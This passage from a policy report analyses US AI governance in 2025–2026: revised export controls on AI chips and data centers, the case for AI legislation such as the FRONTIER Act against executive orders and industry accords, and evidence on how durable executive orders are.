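| Worldwide license requirement | Covered advanced AI chips going to any country | Removed |
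| Country allowances | Limited chips for middle-tier countries | Removed |
| Model-weight control | Required licenses for the weights of the most powerful closed models | Removed |
| Exceptions for top-tier countries and for small orders | Allowed some exports without a license | Removed |
| License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Allows some exports of advanced chips for development and manufacturing | Kept |
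| Worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule | Applies US controls to advanced chips made abroad with US technology, whatever their destination | Kept |
| Licenses for countries of security, missile or arms-embargo concern | Cover advanced chips going to those countries | Restored |
| Licenses for five more countries | Cover advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | Added |
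| Data center control | Covers chips for data centers that serve companies from China and similar countries | Added |

BIS chose the five countries because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning buyers there might pass chips on to China. The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. All five had been in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, so a license requirement came back for them, but without a fixed allowance.

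American companies get much better terms than before. Exporters can supply a company in the five countries without a license if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporters file monthly reports. Gayed gives 1 December 2026 as the first deadline. The AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, would have limited how much of their computing power even American cloud companies could place outside the top tier of countries.

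The data center control applies in every country. An exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 760 H100s, to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide these applications case by case. A data center that takes on such customers after buying the chips also needs a license. BIS exempted recommendation systems like those of online shops and social media companies because it did not consider them the same threat to security.

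The control considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but, as Wiley points out, does not fully reverse it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Morrison Foerster, however, thought the rule made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center projects with Chinese customers had been legal.

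Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January, so it may still change the details.

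## Does this record support making AI policy by statute?

The record supports a statute that gives agencies or companies specific duties. It offers much less support for one that only lets officials act, and it contradicts the common claim that executive policy disappears with the president who made it. By 2026, however, many people wanted legislation for reasons that had little to do with how long policies last.

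### The case for legislation

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most direct argument about durability, writing in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI policy can only be "built to last if it's written by both parties". They released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026 and later introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. According to Obernolte's office, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to publish information about them, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with requirements that vary by company size.

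Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, worried more about how the government uses the powers it already has. On 12 June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. Bullock took no position on whether this was justified, but objected that officials had scrambled to act under powers Congress never designed for such systems, and that Anthropic had no due process. Some in the industry also disliked the unpredictability. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation now called his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed.

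Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules that cover the whole industry. In September 2026, he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full "recursive self-improvement" (AI building ever better AI), and a slower pace of frontier development.

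Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can worsen the risks, but did not trust the industry to restrain itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

### The administration's alternative

The Trump administration prefers executive orders and agreements with companies. The June order on testing models before release, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating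 them.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its "four layers of controls and auditing" are to include outside assessment and independent board-level supervision, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is weaker than an executive order, since a company could apparently abandon it without legal penalty. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but called it "a start". The text leaves room for future "laws or regulations".

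On the same day, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also asked Congress to write the term into law, so he evidently saw some advantage in setting it by statute.

Executive action was faster than legislation. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. Trump signed the testing order in June, and by 3 August officials had finalized the voluntary framework it called for. But an official gave no details about its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. If officials keep such a framework private, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a later administration has weakened it.

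A statute could also allow for changes in technology. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the FRONTIER Act would not write detailed technical standards into law. It would license independent organizations to judge whether each large developer has an adequate plan for reducing catastrophic risk.

Brookings argued that the useful parts of executive policy last even without a statute, and that continuity between the OMB memoranda would keep agencies' spending on AI experts and oversight worthwhile under successive administrations. But it was writing about the government's own use of AI and did not argue against legislation. Its argument applies poorly to rules for private companies, which may welcome the end of a requirement even after paying to comply with it.

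Congress may not act soon. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described both Trump and Congress as in no hurry. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) found an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the incoming Congress, but noted that any bill would have to survive a veto by a president who favors light regulation. A later Congress that wanted to repeal an AI law could also face a veto.

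### How long executive orders last

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) analyzed executive orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that presidents are more likely to revoke orders whose policies they disagree with. Thrower also expected orders signed under divided government, when the other party controls at least part of Congress, to last longer because they tend to be more moderate.

A later article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, *Executive Action That Lasts*, extended the data to January 2021 and covered nearly 6,500 orders. About three-quarters of them were never revoked. That share overstates how much policy continues, because many orders stay on the books long after they have served their purpose. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders at once, about 23 percent of all revocations in Thrower's original data. Thrower's main effects are weaker when those revocations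 are excluded.

The article's explanation is that some orders have results that are hard to undo. It separates orders that directly release, move or assign government property or staff from orders that mainly set rules or start a process. About 41 percent were in the first group. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these, compared with 30 percent of the others.

The researchers then estimated the chance that an order would be revoked in the next full presidential term. They left out ceremonial orders and adjusted for conditions such as war, inflation and election years. The average chance was 11 percent. It was 6.6 percentage points lower for orders with hard-to-reverse results, about 4.5 points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who signed the order did so under unified government.

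Revoking an order does not always restore the earlier situation. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armored vehicles and some other military equipment from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment, and the article found no general increase in the weapons in circulation.

Biden's AI order mostly gave agencies tasks, and his successor came from the other party, so the estimates put it at higher risk than average. But Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed it, which on Thrower's reasoning should have helped it last. Even higher-risk orders usually survive the next term, so the averages gave no reason to expect a revocation on the first day.

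These studies are also of limited use for the wider dispute. They count orders, but most of the AI policies at issue were memoranda, regulations or standards. They would record Biden's AI order as revoked, although OMB kept much of what the order had produced. The studies do not compare orders with statutes either, and *Executive Action That Lasts* notes that researchers had not explicitly examined which of the two is more durable.

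### Which explanation fits the AI cases?

The table compares nine policies on five possible explanations for their survival: legal form, a statutory duty, established practice, industry opposition and partisan content. Industry opposition is hard to measure consistently, so the table instead shows whether a policy put binding duties on companies. A policy counts as partisan if it touches a long-running dispute between the parties, such as the one over diversity.

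| Policy | Legal form | Statutory duty? | Established by January 2025? | Binding on companies? | Partisan? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI inventories | OMB memorandum | Yes | Yes | No | No | Kept |
| Chief AI officers | OMB memorandum | No | Yes | No | No | Kept |
| Tests for group disparities | OMB memorandum | Only in general terms | Barely | No | Yes | Dropped |
| NIST risk framework | Voluntary standard | Yes | Yes | No | In parts | Kept; White House recommended deletions |
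| Government testing of new models | Voluntary agreements | No | Since August 2024 | No | No | Kept |
| Reporting by developers | Executive order and proposed regulation | No | Pilot survey only | Yes | No | Ended |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | No | No | Yes | No | Unenforced, then mostly removed |
| Chip controls on China | Regulation | No | Since 2022 | Yes | No | Kept, with amendments |
| Controls on investment in China | Executive order and regulation | No | Barely | Yes | No | Kept, then written into law |

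A policy's legal form explains little about whether it survived. OMB can replace a memorandum within weeks, yet it kept much of its two AI memoranda in their replacements. Commerce stopped applying the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release, even though the rule was a codified regulation. But export rules are a poor test of regulations in general because they lack the usual procedural protections. If an agency had made a similar announcement about an ordinary regulation, opponents would have had a better chance of challenging it in court.

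Policies fared better when a statute specifically required them. Both such policies, the inventories and the NIST framework, survived. But chief AI officers survived without a statutory duty, and a duty in general terms was not enough to save the tests for group disparities.

Established practice helps explain why the post of chief AI officer survived. Brookings reported that at least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, so abolishing the post would have meant undoing working arrangements. By contrast, companies had not yet had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule when Commerce set it aside. Established practice does not explain why the investment controls survived, because they had been in effect for only 18 days when Trump took office.

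The burden on companies explains why developer reporting and the AI Diffusion Rule ended, but not why the chip and investment controls on China survived. A better explanation may be that the administration removed burdens on companies when it did not share the policy's aim. It wanted to restrict China's access to technology but did not want to ration chips to friendly countries. That explanation comes from the same nine cases it is meant to explain, so it would need testing on others.

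If policies survived because the new president liked them, the record supports the case for legislation more than the amount of continuity would suggest. Nothing protects such policies from a later president who dislikes them, and companies and agencies can plan around a policy only if they can tell in advance that it will last.

### Permission and duty in practice

A statute that only permits the executive branch to act does not make its policies durable. Within two years, the executive branch used the same export-control powers to issue the AI Diffusion Rule, abandon it, restrict access to Fable 5 and impose different chip controls. None of these steps required Congress to change the law.

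The Great American AI Act would have imposed some duties and left other matters to discretion. Bullock explains that the draft would have given CAISI, the government's model-testing office, a basis in statute, authorized $100 million a year for it, and required audits of developers. But the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. CAISI could have penalized a company for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice.

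Much would also depend on the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules. Bullock conceded that it might do this poorly, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. He still thought the legal powers were worth creating because later officials might want to use them. But he opposed the draft as written because, for three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate AI development. If Commerce neglected its task during that time, states could not easily fill the gap.

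A statute can keep a duty in force without ensuring that it produces much or is met on time. California requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and Bullock describes xAI's as "barebones" but legally sufficient. OMB missed its deadline under the federal AI in Government Act by two and a half years, and the Act set no penalty.

### One president's preferences

Trump's second administration kept some policies that his first had begun. According to Brookings, Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 and another order from his first term set early expectations for AI inventories and risk-based principles. The White House website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* still lists the 2020 order and one from 2019 among Trump's orders on AI. OMB may therefore have kept the inventories partly because they were Trump's own policy.

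Trump's earlier AI orders cannot explain everything that lasted. Brookings credits Biden with establishing the post of chief AI officer and describes OMB's 2024 guidance as the first binding safeguards across the government. Biden also built on Trump's 2020 principles, so part of the policy has now survived two changes of party in the White House. Still, a president without earlier AI orders of his own might have kept less in 2025.

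### From order to law

The controls on investment in China show how executive action can lead to legislation. In August 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14105, which told the Treasury Department to restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum technology and AI. Treasury's regulation took effect on 2 January 2025. Trump left it in place, and in December 2025 he signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which gave the controls a statutory basis and broadened them.

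*Persistent Unilateral Action* offers one theoretical explanation for such cases. In its model, a sympathetic president who acts alone on behalf of a politically weak group can gradually soften opposition. The investment controls fit this model imperfectly because members of Congress had proposed similar measures before Biden's order. The order therefore did not create the demand for such a program, though it may have given Congress a working one to copy.

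### Limits of the evidence

All nine cases come from one change of president, and they include the most prominent disputes, so they cannot show how often executive AI policy lasts. The cases are also not independent. OMB handled three and BIS another three, so one office's preferences could explain several results. The incoming president had also held the office before, which is unusual.

Congress had not passed a statute regulating AI developers, so the transition did not test whether one would survive. The statutory duties that survived applied to OMB, NIST and other agencies. They cost AI companies little, so the companies had no strong reason to lobby for repeal.
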